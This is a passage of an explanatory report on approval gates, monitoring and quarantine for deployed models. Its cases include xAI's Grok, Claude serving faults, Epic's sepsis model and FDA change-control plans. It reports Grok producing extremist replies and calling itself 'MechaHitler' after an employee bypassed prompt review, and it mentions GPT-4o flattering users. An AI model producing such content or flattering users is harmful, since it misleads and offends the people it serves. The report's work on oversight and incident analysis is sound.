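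xAI said that the change was unauthorised and that someone had "circumvented" its review process for prompts. It did not name the person or explain how the change got through. The company had apparently had a similar failure before. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, it had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

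A review process that one employee can bypass at night is only a policy, and it can't reliably block unapproved changes until software enforces it.

xAI promised three remedies: checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, publication of its prompts so that anyone could inspect each change, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

### Grok in July: old instructions came back

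The July change was harder to see. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code that runs before a request reaches the model, and the update unexpectedly added old instructions that the company had stopped using. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the lines that xAI blamed. One was an instruction not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Two others were instructions to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering and to keep its replies engaging. Grok therefore produced more extremist content in threads that already contained it, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

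According to *Groks instructies*, a web page that reprints xAI's statement, staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July, and xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update. At least three of those hours passed after the company knew that something was wrong, even though it had promised a monitoring team in May. The switch-off amounted to a quarantine, but people triggered it and nothing replaced the bot. Before declaring the problem solved, xAI deleted the instructions and tested the bot on re-created versions of the threads that had triggered the worst replies. GovLLM does not specify any such test for leaving quarantine.

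In a letter obtained by Jewish Insider, Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, told members of Congress that nobody had altered the model's parameters or training data. She located the fault in the layer that connects the bot to X. xAI has a demanding test for new models. It tests the model alone, then the complete bot with its system prompt and tools, using a range of user types found on X. But xAI says it runs those tests before connecting a new model version, and in July the model version had not changed. xAI also said it routinely tests changes to the bot, so perhaps someone did test the update, but without hostile threads that would have exposed the fault.

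Lim was replying to a letter that House members sent Musk on 10 July, before xAI explained the posts. They asked why people shouldn't conclude that Grok's output reflected its training data, if it produced Nazi ideology as soon as certain filters were removed. Tom Suozzi, who helped lead the letter, welcomed her reply as thorough, but it does not fully answer their question. xAI's experiments identified the lines that triggered the behaviour, but another model might have refused to praise Hitler even with the same lines. A promotion gate for models can test whether a candidate would refuse by running it with some deliberately bad instructions.

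Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that over the 4 July weekend xAI had also added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI attributes the failure to the later change, made within days of this one, but has not published its experiments, so outsiders cannot tell how much the earlier change contributed.

Publishing the prompts did not help in July. The software developer Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about political correctness was missing from the history of the published prompts. xAI copied prompts to the public page by hand, and he urged it to make the page update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. In September 2026 the company's code page, now under the name SpaceXAI, showed that the collection had last changed on 18 November 2025.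 The public copy was probably out of date, since otherwise xAI would have left its prompts unchanged for almost ten months.

Less is known about the other promises. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), sent by US lawmakers in July 2025, asked which of the May checks xAI had put in place. Lim's letter, a reply to a different group, mentions additional tests before release. The problem also recurred in some form. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) records another investigation in March 2026 but gives no cause, so it isn't evidence that another change avoided review.

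### A gate for the whole configuration

A gate that checked only new model versions would miss similar changes to the benefits office's chatbot. The chatbot's answers also depend on its prompt, *retrieval* (a search step that finds documents and adds them to the prompt), the tools it can use, its settings, and the surrounding code.

| Part | A change that a model gate would miss | What the wider gate should check |
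|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A new line tells the chatbot to match the applicant's tone | The exact text, and answers to angry or abusive applicants |
| Retrieval | Someone uploads last year's benefit rates | Questions whose right answers depend on the current documents |
| Tools | The chatbot can now open claim files | Requests for another person's file, which it should refuse |
| Settings | More questions go to a smaller, cheaper model | Separate scores for every model that may answer |
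| Surrounding code | An update adds old instructions to each request | The complete request that reaches the model, before and after the update |

Settings can also change without anyone editing them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, ChatGPT used a *router*, a program that decides which of several models answers each question. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included users' preferences, so its choices could shift between releases in response to the kind of feedback that had led to problems in April. Because such a component has no finished version to approve, an organisation has to approve limits on what it may do and monitor whether it stays within them.

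For the parts that stay fixed, the office can calculate a *hash*, a short code that changes if anything in the approved files changes. The production software recalculates the hash and does not start unless it matches an approved one. This would stop an edit like the one in May, unless the person making the edit could also approve the new hash or disable the check.

It might not catch a fault like the one in July, when other code could have added text to the prompt while the published prompt file stayed the same. To catch such a fault, the office could keep 200 sample questions, run them through the old and new software, and compare the complete requests sent to the model. If an update isn't meant to affect the instructions, the requests should be identical, and a person would review any difference. The reviewer wouldn't have to judge whether the chatbot's answers are offensive, and would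 see the added lines immediately if the sample questions triggered them.

The gate must also allow emergency changes. OpenAI's Sunday-night prompt edit reduced the harm while engineers prepared the rollback, and a two-day review would have delayed the edit. The office could let two authorised people make such an edit after a short automatic test. The edit would expire after 48 hours unless it passed the full review. Restoring a configuration that has already passed review needs less scrutiny, as long as the documents and tools it relies on haven't changed.

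### Which faults quarantine would have caught

The GPT-4o and Grok failures need different fixes to the approval process. OpenAI put the GPT-4o update through its usual review, so requiring approval for the whole configuration would not have stopped it. Better tests would not have stopped Grok's May change, because the person who made it avoided the review. Automatic quarantine would also have treated the two failures differently.

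Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 of Grok's replies an hour for hate speech. It normally flags one in 10,000, but after a bad update it flags one in 100. If the software quarantines the bot whenever at least three replies are flagged in an hour, a bad update has a 99.7% chance of triggering quarantine within the first hour. False alarms would occur about once every nine months, if flagged replies occur independently. These rates are invented, but a score that measures the right thing can easily detect a change this large, even one made at 11 p.m. without review.

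Quarantine based on scores from the user trial would not have helped with GPT-4o. Users gave HH good ratings and came back more often, so those scores would probably have stayed well above any threshold while the model flattered users. OpenAI found the fault because ChatGPT's users complained loudly in public. People waiting for benefits may not complain, so the office would need to count complaints and also have caseworkers regularly read a random sample of the chatbot's conversations.

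## Claude in August and September 2025: a fall in quality that monitoring missed

Complaints also exposed faults at Anthropic, whose Claude models gave some users worse answers for about a month in the summer of 2025. The faults were in the *serving system*, the machines and software that pass a request to a model and turn its calculations into text. The models had not changed. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives the company's account.

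Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it directly or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own software, so a model can fail on one group of machines while working normally on the others.

### Three faults in one month

| Fault | Cause | Models and dates | Share of requests | Fix |
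|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Sonnet 4, from 5 August | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Corrected routing from 4 September, complete by 18 September |
| Stray characters | A wrong setting on TPU servers | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | No figure published | Rollback on 2 September, and a new test before deployment |
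| Lost words | New code exposed a bug in the TPU compiler, which translates programs for the chip | Haiku 3.5, from 25 or 26 August; probably Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests | No figure published | Rollback on 4 September (Haiku) and 12 September (Opus 3), then a more exact method |

The first fault was small until 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests among servers. Many more short requests then went to the long-text servers. The routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, the next ones probably would too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

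The second fault sometimes gave a high probability to *tokens* (words or pieces of words) that should almost never appear. For example, someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer.

The third bug was the hardest to find. Claude gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software picks at random among the most likely ones. Anthropic used an approximate method to find those quickly on TPUs. It was supposed to make mistakes only about the least likely tokens, but because of the compiler bug it sometimes dropped the most likely one. For example, if Claude gives "Paris" a probability of 97% as the capital of France and the software drops it, the software picks from the remaining 3% and the user gets a wrong answer.

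An earlier workaround had hidden this bug. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024 after noticing that the TPU software occasionally dropped the most likely token. They later traced the dropped tokens to two parts of the calculation that used different numerical precision and so could rank different tokens as most likely. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug. Anyone who approved that change would have seen a sensible repair. The bug also came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

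### What the tests measured

Outright failures are easy to notice. Anthropic posted a public notice seven minutes after Claude began returning errors at 00:50 UTC on 22 September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). But a misrouted request in August 2025 still returned fluent text, so an error counter would have recorded it as a success.

Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics to judge the text itself. It also used spot checks by engineers and canary releases, according to the full postmortem (Anthropic, 2026, in Chinese translation). None of these caught the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If Claude broke a program and then repaired it, the program would get full marks on a coding benchmark that only runs the finished version, though a user would have waited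 longer and perhaps paid more for it.

The company also admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations, and noise makes a fault that affects few requests very hard to detect. Suppose Claude answers 90% of requests acceptably, and a fault lowers that to 60% for 1% of requests. The overall rate falls by 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 points. The 30-point loss is invented, because Anthropic did not publish how much quality the affected requests lost. Even in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were affected, the same loss would lower the overall rate only to 85.2%, so a quarantine threshold of 85% would not have triggered.

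MarginLab, an outside tracker, runs Claude Code on 50 programming problems a day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that the pass rate has to change by about 13.8 points to be statistically significant over 50 results, and by 2.3 points over 1,400. The detectable change shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of results, so detecting a 0.3-point fall would take about 82,000 results, or four and a half years of daily tests.

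Scoring each group of servers separately makes the fault far easier to find. If each group gets 20 test questions and 5 or more unacceptable answers trigger an alarm, a healthy group has a 4% chance of a false alarm and the faulty group has a 95% chance of being detected. A company with 50 groups would still get about two false alarms per round, so it should retest any group that triggers an alarm before acting.

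Test questions must also take the same route as users' requests. If engineers send them straight to a correctly configured server, the answers will be fine even when the router is misdirecting users' requests. For this reason, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also promised to develop tests that distinguish working from broken software more reliably.

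### Conversations that engineers could not read

An engineer who suspects a fault would normally read some of the bad answers. Anthropic's privacy and security controls limit when and how its engineers can open users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. These controls protected people who had told Claude about their health or their employer's secrets, but also kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs.

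An organisation can do some monitoring without having staff read users' conversations. Software could count the English-language conversations in which Thai or Chinese characters appear unexpectedly, and report only the totals for each group of servers. This would work well for the second fault, but it can detect only symptoms that somebody has thought of. Staff at the benefits office could also send its chatbot questions from invented applicants and read the replies freely. For faults that only real conversations trigger, the office would need applicants' permission to read their conversations, and it would be natural to ask when somebody complains.

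### Complaints as a signal

Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. It began investigating late in the month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Negative reports rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change. McAllister explains that the company had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes.

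The complaints were also contradictory. Sticky routing meant that some users kept getting bad responses while others noticed nothing, and from 25 August there were three faults with different symptoms on different machines. Taken together, the complaints looked like random inconsistency. Still, in its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for the "detailed community reports" that had helped it isolate the bugs. Reports about Opus 3 also matched the compiler bug already found in Haiku, so engineers rolled back the faulty code for Opus 3 too.

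Complaints are much more informative when each one records which machine produced the answer. Suppose a service has a million users, and one in 1,000 complains in an ordinary week. A fault on some servers then raises the rate to one in 100 among the 1% of users they serve. Total complaints rise from 1,000 to 1,090, which could look like ordinary variation, but complaints about those servers rise from 10 to 100.

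OpenAI built such a record in October 2025, after weeks of complaints about its coding agent, Codex. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that neither the staff's own use nor the main product metrics had shown any immediate evidence of a problem. A new feedback command let engineers trace a conversation to the hardware that had handled it. Engineers also tested each type of hardware separately and removed some older machines from service after finding slight problems on them. Another bug, which made Codex switch languages mid-sentence, had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

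But the Codex team found no single large fault that explained the complaints. Performance had fallen partly because Codex was summarising earlier conversation in a growing share of sessions to free up space, and its accuracy dropped with each summary. A rise in complaints is therefore a good reason to investigate but a poor trigger for automatic quarantine, since complaints can reflect a real decline that no faulty release caused. They can also follow a rumour, and a rival could send them in bulk.

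### Which part to take out of service

Suspending Sonnet 4 in early August would have withdrawn a model that was handling more than 99% of its requests on the right servers. Switching its users to another Claude model later in the month might have made things worse, because Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5 also had faults by then. An older model such as Opus 3 would not have been safe either, because the compiler bug probably affected it too.

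For the second fault, the right quarantine was to remove the group of misconfigured TPU servers. This would have reduced capacity, but the other servers could have kept running the same models. The first fault needed a narrower quarantine. The long-text servers presumably worked well for long texts and failed only on short requests, so the router only had to stop sending short requests there. Shutting those servers down would have cut off the people they were meant for.

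An organisation that wants to quarantine parts of a serving system has to store the hardware type, software version, route and kind of request with each score, as well as the model's name. It should put the same test questions to every part, because parts that serve different users can have different scores even when all are healthy. If scores fall everywhere at once, the model or its prompt is a likely cause. If they fall in one part while the same model does well elsewhere, engineers should take that part out of service or roll back its last change, and leave the model alone.

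Most customers cannot see which server answered them. If the benefits office had bought Claude directly from Anthropic, all three faults could have affected its chatbot. If it had used Vertex AI, it would almost certainly have noticed nothing, because the two TPU faults did not affect outside platforms and misrouting there was extremely rare. The office could send a fixed set of questions through two suppliers every day and, if only one gets worse, move its traffic to the other. This may be the closest a customer can come to quarantining a server.

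### The next faults, in spring 2026

Anthropic's new monitoring did not catch the next decline in time. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code again complained for weeks, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to shorten waiting times. It reversed this on 7 April.
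- On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between uses of its tools. It removed this on 20 April.

These faults were in the product built around the model, while the promises of September 2025 mostly concerned the serving system. Anthropic says it could confirm immediately that the serving layer was sound, which narrowed the search, but it does not credit the new evaluations for this. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems at first. As in 2025, users supplied the examples that led to the fixes. According to the blog post *Claude Code Was Broken for 6 Weeks*, the director of AI at the chipmaker AMD filed an audit of 6,852 sessions on 2 April, three weeks before Anthropic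 published its findings.

The company was also slow to accept users' complaints. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users cancelled their subscriptions. A company that depends on complaints to find faults loses its best evidence when it treats them as user error.

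The change to the default was a different kind of failure, because Anthropic's tests had worked. They showed slightly lower quality at medium effort, and the company judged this acceptable in exchange for faster answers. It told users about the change and let them switch back, though most kept the default. Monitoring cannot prevent a decline that the people in charge have seen and accepted. To prevent this one, the approver would have had to ask customers whether they wanted faster answers at slightly lower quality.

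The memory bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and employees' daily use. Two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. The word limit had also passed several weeks of testing. Engineers later removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, which they could have run before the release. One showed a 3% drop.

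Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also wants more employees to use the same version as the public, and it plans longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality. With a gradual release, engineers would probably have caught the memory bug only if they had scored long-idle sessions separately, because Claude kept its reasoning in all other sessions.

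## Hospital models: switching off a sepsis alarm and approving changes in advance

Complaints from staff also led the University of Michigan's hospital to switch off a model for predicting *sepsis* in April 2020. Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection and a leading cause of death in hospitals. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, supplied the model to hundreds of US hospitals. The model gave every patient a score from 0 to 100, meant as the percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours. On Michigan's wards, a score of 6 or higher triggered an alert.

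### Who switched it off, and on what signal

The committee that governs the hospital's clinical AI made the decision. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the committee's chair co-wrote, attributes the spurious alerts to the pandemic. The hospital's patients had changed, and so had the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that suggested a bacterial infection in February might mean COVID-19 in April, so this was real drift.

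Nurses raised the problem with the alerts. In *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Piatek quotes the committee's chair, Karandeep Singh, who recalled that alerts had reached levels that "felt untenable". The hospital paused them three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Neither account mentions a monitored score crossing a threshold, so this was a quarantine by human judgement. Neither names a fallback, so staff presumably went back to recognising sepsis without the model.

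In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the model's alerts at Michigan and elsewhere, at most one per patient per day.

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
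| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients, but this explains only part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have had an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients), not to 21%. The other 410 alerts a day came from patients who were sicker than before or whom the model misjudged. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear how many came from each group.

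The committee could pause the alerts without knowing which explanation was right, because even accurate alerts are a problem when nobody has time to answer them, but it would need to know before choosing a repair. The model needed retraining if the relationship between fever and sepsis had changed, while the hospital needed more staff or a higher alert threshold if the patients were simply sicker.

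The share of patients with alerts would also have been a good live check, because it can be calculated without diagnoses. It stayed at 9% or 10% for the eight weeks before the first case. A limit of 12% would have triggered in the third week of the pandemic, perhaps a week before Michigan's pause. Figures from a single hospital would be noisier than this average, though.

### The model was already weak

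A separate study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), had tested the model on 38,455 stays at the same hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, before the pandemic. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and only 12% of those involved sepsis. Its *AUC*, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not, was 0.63. Random guessing would give 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

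Epic objected that Michigan's low alert threshold produced more false alerts, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. That is a fair point about false alerts, but a higher threshold would have raised the share of missed cases above 67%, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

The two sides also disagreed about when sepsis begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict when doctors would notice sepsis, which is of little use to them. A later study used only data from before patients received any tests or treatment, and found the model no more accurate than chance (University of Michigan's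 *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024)).

The promotion gate was the place to catch this weakness. Quarantine would have missed it, because a rule triggered by a drop from the usual performance does nothing when the usual performance is poor. Finlayson and colleagues advise hospitals to consider running a model silently before using it in a new setting, in effect a shadow run. In their checklist, they also ask technical staff to flag any change upstream of a model, such as a records update that redefines a variable without notice.

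### What has replaced it

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune on their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan's. All four had been using the original for live alerts until they switched to the new version, so Michigan had evidently resumed using it. The study does not report when, or on what evidence.

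The original kept running silently during the test, so both versions scored the same patients. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and the new version's ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Most alerts are still false because sepsis is rare. Of 1,000 patients at Michigan, about 41 develop it. With the threshold set to catch 60% of those cases, the model flags 25 of the 41 and 163 of the other 959, so about 13% of its alerts are correct.

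The 60% figure overstates the share of sepsis cases the model would catch. The study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available, because the model makes no reliable predictions for them. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so the model would catch about 42% of all cases there.

To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its threshold at 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to use 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss most of its cases or give its nurses far too many alerts. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

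### How a useful alert spoils its own score

The benefits office can find out whether an application was complex even after acting on the classifier's answer, but a hospital often can't find out whether an alert was correct, because the alert leads to treatment, which changes what happens to the patient.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis unless they are treated early. A model flags 60 of them, along with 90 patients who would not develop it. In a shadow run, where nobody acts on the flags, the model catches 60% of cases and 40% of its flags are correct. Once the hospital switches on the alerts, early antibiotics prevent sepsis in 30 of the 60. The records now show 70 cases, of which the model flagged 30, so it appears to catch 43% of cases with only 20% of its flags correct. If treatment had worked for all 60, the model would appear to catch no cases. A rule that quarantined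 any model catching fewer than half of cases would remove this one because its alerts had prevented sepsis.

The distortion can also go the other way and make an alarm look more accurate than it is. Researchers often identify sepsis from records of what clinicians did, and Wong and colleagues (2026) counted a patient as infected only if somebody had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt both, so it can help create the record used to count it as correct. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the new version's measured accuracy. It may also have biased the comparison in the new version's favour, because only its alerts reached clinicians. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new version was introduced, which is reassuring but not conclusive, since prevented cases and extra diagnoses could cancel out.

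A shadow run before release gives a hospital one undistorted measurement, which goes out of date. To get another, the hospital could hide a small random share of alerts and compare those patients' outcomes with the outcomes of patients whose alerts were shown. Some patients would miss a warning that might have helped them. Hiding alerts is easier to defend while it is uncertain whether they help. As of 2021, according to Wong and colleagues, nobody had shown that sepsis warning systems reliably improve patients' outcomes.

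Automatic quarantine is safer when it relies on measures that treatment cannot change, such as missing inputs or a comparison with doctors' blind review of the same records. A committee is better suited to judging outcome scores because it can investigate why they fell.

### What patients lose when a model goes

In the 2018–2019 evaluation, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. That is about four a week, so a month's pause would have removed the warning for about 17 such patients. For each of them, it would also have spared staff from dealing with alerts in 38 hospital stays. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how often a warning changes the treatment, which these figures do not measure, and on what else the nurses would do with the time.

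Epic pointed to a study of 11,500 patients in which its system was associated with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. This does not prove that the model saved anyone, because a hospital that installs a warning system may also improve its sepsis care in other ways at the same time. But it is a reason not to assume that withdrawing the model is the safe choice.

Switching off a model becomes riskier the longer a hospital has used it. Wong and colleagues (2026) would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the models, which began as an extra check, had become something the four health systems depended on for clinical care. Nurses who have worked with alerts for years may also have lost the habit of screening patients themselves.

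As a fallback, a hospital could return to an older kind of warning system, which used simple rules based on vital signs and blood tests. These rules were less accurate than the new version, but they don't depend on Epic's model. The hospital could also take milder steps than a full stop, such as raising the alert threshold, suppressing repeat alerts about the same patient for eight hours, or pausing alerts only on the COVID-19 wards. Or it could hide every alert while the software keeps calculating scores, so that the committee has fresh evidence when it decides whether to bring the model back.

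### Approving changes before anyone makes them

A hospital committee can stop using a manufacturer's model but can't repair it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that meets the legal definition of one. A manufacturer ordinarily needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has exempted changes that follow a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA approves along with the device.

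The current guidance for AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It is not binding, and it asks for the same three parts as the FDA's version of December 2024:

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach. The FDA recommends only a "limited number" of changes, as FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) notes.
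- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The criteria for passing are fixed in advance.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

A plan can cover both manual and automatic updates, but every change has to stay within the device's intended use. If an update fails the plan's criteria, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan and has to apply for authorisation in the usual way. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a manufacturer that ignores its plan risks having its device classed as adulterated or misbranded, both violations of US device law. The law also lets the FDA require a plan to provide for notification if the changed device does not work as intended.

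Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) through all three of its main routes to market. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) finalised principles for adopting such plans elsewhere (RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* treats the FDA's plan as the most developed guide to the Act's own rule on planned changes.

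### One update made under a plan

Published accounts of actual updates are rare. One is about Fibresolve, software that reads chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. The first version used only the scan, and the second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The manufacturer made this change under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device.

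*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer. The new version found 37 of the 83 people with the disease, and the old one found 34. Of the 217 people without it, the new version correctly cleared 191 and the old one 188. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the plan required only evidence that the new version was less than 10 percentage points worse. The share of cases found rose by an estimated 3.6 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 9.1.

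On its own, the 10-point margin would allow a version that truly missed about eight more of the 83 patients than the old one. The plan also kept the original device's absolute requirements to find more than 30% of cases and clear more than 80% of people without the disease. If the manufacturer applies the 30% requirement to all 83 patients, a version has to find about 33 of them to show that its true rate is above 30%. The old version found 34, so this requirement would be much stricter than the margin. This supports the earlier advice to compare a candidate with both a fixed threshold and the incumbent.

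It also matters which version an update is compared with. Three updates that each lost 4 points could all pass if the manufacturer compared each one only with its predecessor, although together they would lose 12. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the framework as comparing updates with the version the FDA originally authorised, which prevents this. Similarly, under US law, a company that seeks clearance for a rival product by comparing it with an existing device must use the version from before any changes under that device's plan.

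The update also falls back to the old version for patients with no record of lung capacity, 29 of the 300. The main weakness is that the test cases date from 2005 to 2018. They make the two versions easy to compare but can't show how either would perform on today's patients.

### What a plan leaves open

In April 2020 nobody had changed the sepsis model, so a plan for approving changes in advance would have had no change to cover. Such a plan might have let Epic retrain the model on pandemic patients sooner, but somebody would first have had to notice the problem and collect enough diagnoses.

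*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators leave manufacturers to work out which measurements should trigger an update or a rollback, and at what level. The FDA's incident database does not fill this gap because it collects individual adverse events, and a gradual decline in accuracy does not count as one. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning.

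AEGIS is software that assesses separately whether a candidate model is fit for release and whether the deployed model is still safe. The researchers tested it on a sepsis model, using invented thresholds. In one round, a candidate caught 70.2% of cases. That was above the 66% minimum, but it was 2.1 points below the original model and the allowed drop was 1.5, so AEGIS referred the candidate to clinicians. In the next round, AEGIS approved a candidate that caught only 69.7%, so anyone adopting the rule should check when the comparison with the original model applies. In the last round, the researchers corrupted the data, and AEGIS both rejected the candidate and raised an alarm about the deployed model. A hospital in that position can trust neither model and has to rely on another fallback.

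In a test on real patient data, AEGIS's drift check detected the difference between two hospitals every time in batches of at least 500 patients, and raised no false alarms. But it examines only the model's inputs, so it could miss a change in how strongly a fever predicts illness.

### A plan or each release?

| | Approving each release | Approving a plan |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator examines | A finished candidate and its results | The rules, before the candidate exists |
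| Bad models that get through | Those whose faults the reviewer overlooks | Those whose faults the agreed tests do not measure |
| Good models held back | Those waiting for review | Those that need a change nobody planned |
| Who decides on the day of release | The regulator | The manufacturer |
| Reach of one bad approval | One release | Every release under the plan |

The last row is the strongest argument for keeping plans narrow. If a plan doesn't require separate results for patients with mild disease, updates under it don't have to provide them. This matters in Fibresolve's case because both versions found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was well preserved. A reviewer who examined each release might eventually ask about these patients.

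Plans also need to limit how many candidates a manufacturer can test. A manufacturer that keeps testing new candidates will eventually get a bad one through by luck, just as a monitor that runs a fresh test every day will eventually raise a false alarm. A reviewer who saw only the successful candidate would also be misled, so either kind of approval should require the manufacturer to report the candidates that failed.

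When every release needs its own review, patients keep using the older model while they wait, a drawback that is easier to overlook. A plan approved in advance suits frequent small improvements that can be checked with the same tests each time. A new kind of input or a new group of patients should get its own review, and the FDA's rules require one for a new intended use.

Patients bear the harm from a bad model under either arrangement, but who is responsible differs. When the regulator approves a release, it has seen the results and shares responsibility for the judgement. Under a plan approved in advance, the manufacturer decides whether the candidate has passed, and it is clearly at fault if it departs from the plan. If the manufacturer follows an inadequate plan, responsibility is harder to assign, because the regulator approved the tests without seeing which models would pass them.

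The hospital may have had no part in either decision, yet its nurses must handle the false alerts. If the manufacturer lets it delay an update, the hospital can first run the new version on its own patients for a few weeks without showing staff the alerts. Hospitals that build their own models have no outside manufacturer to rely on. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, so that these models are neither treated as commercial devices nor left unregulated (RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*).

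## Finance: rules that already require sign-off and an emergency stop

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires investment firms in the EU to have a person approve a trading algorithm before release and to be able to stop it afterwards. The regulation supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, and covers *algorithmic trading*, in which a program decides at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. The rules also apply to machine-learning models that do this, though most such programs are ordinary software.

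The text appears unchanged since its adoption. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national supervisors, has worked on a recast of the sister regulation for exchanges and other trading venues rather than this one, as Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA Final Report on SI notification, the volume cap and transparency calculations* (2025) shows.

### A named person approves each algorithm

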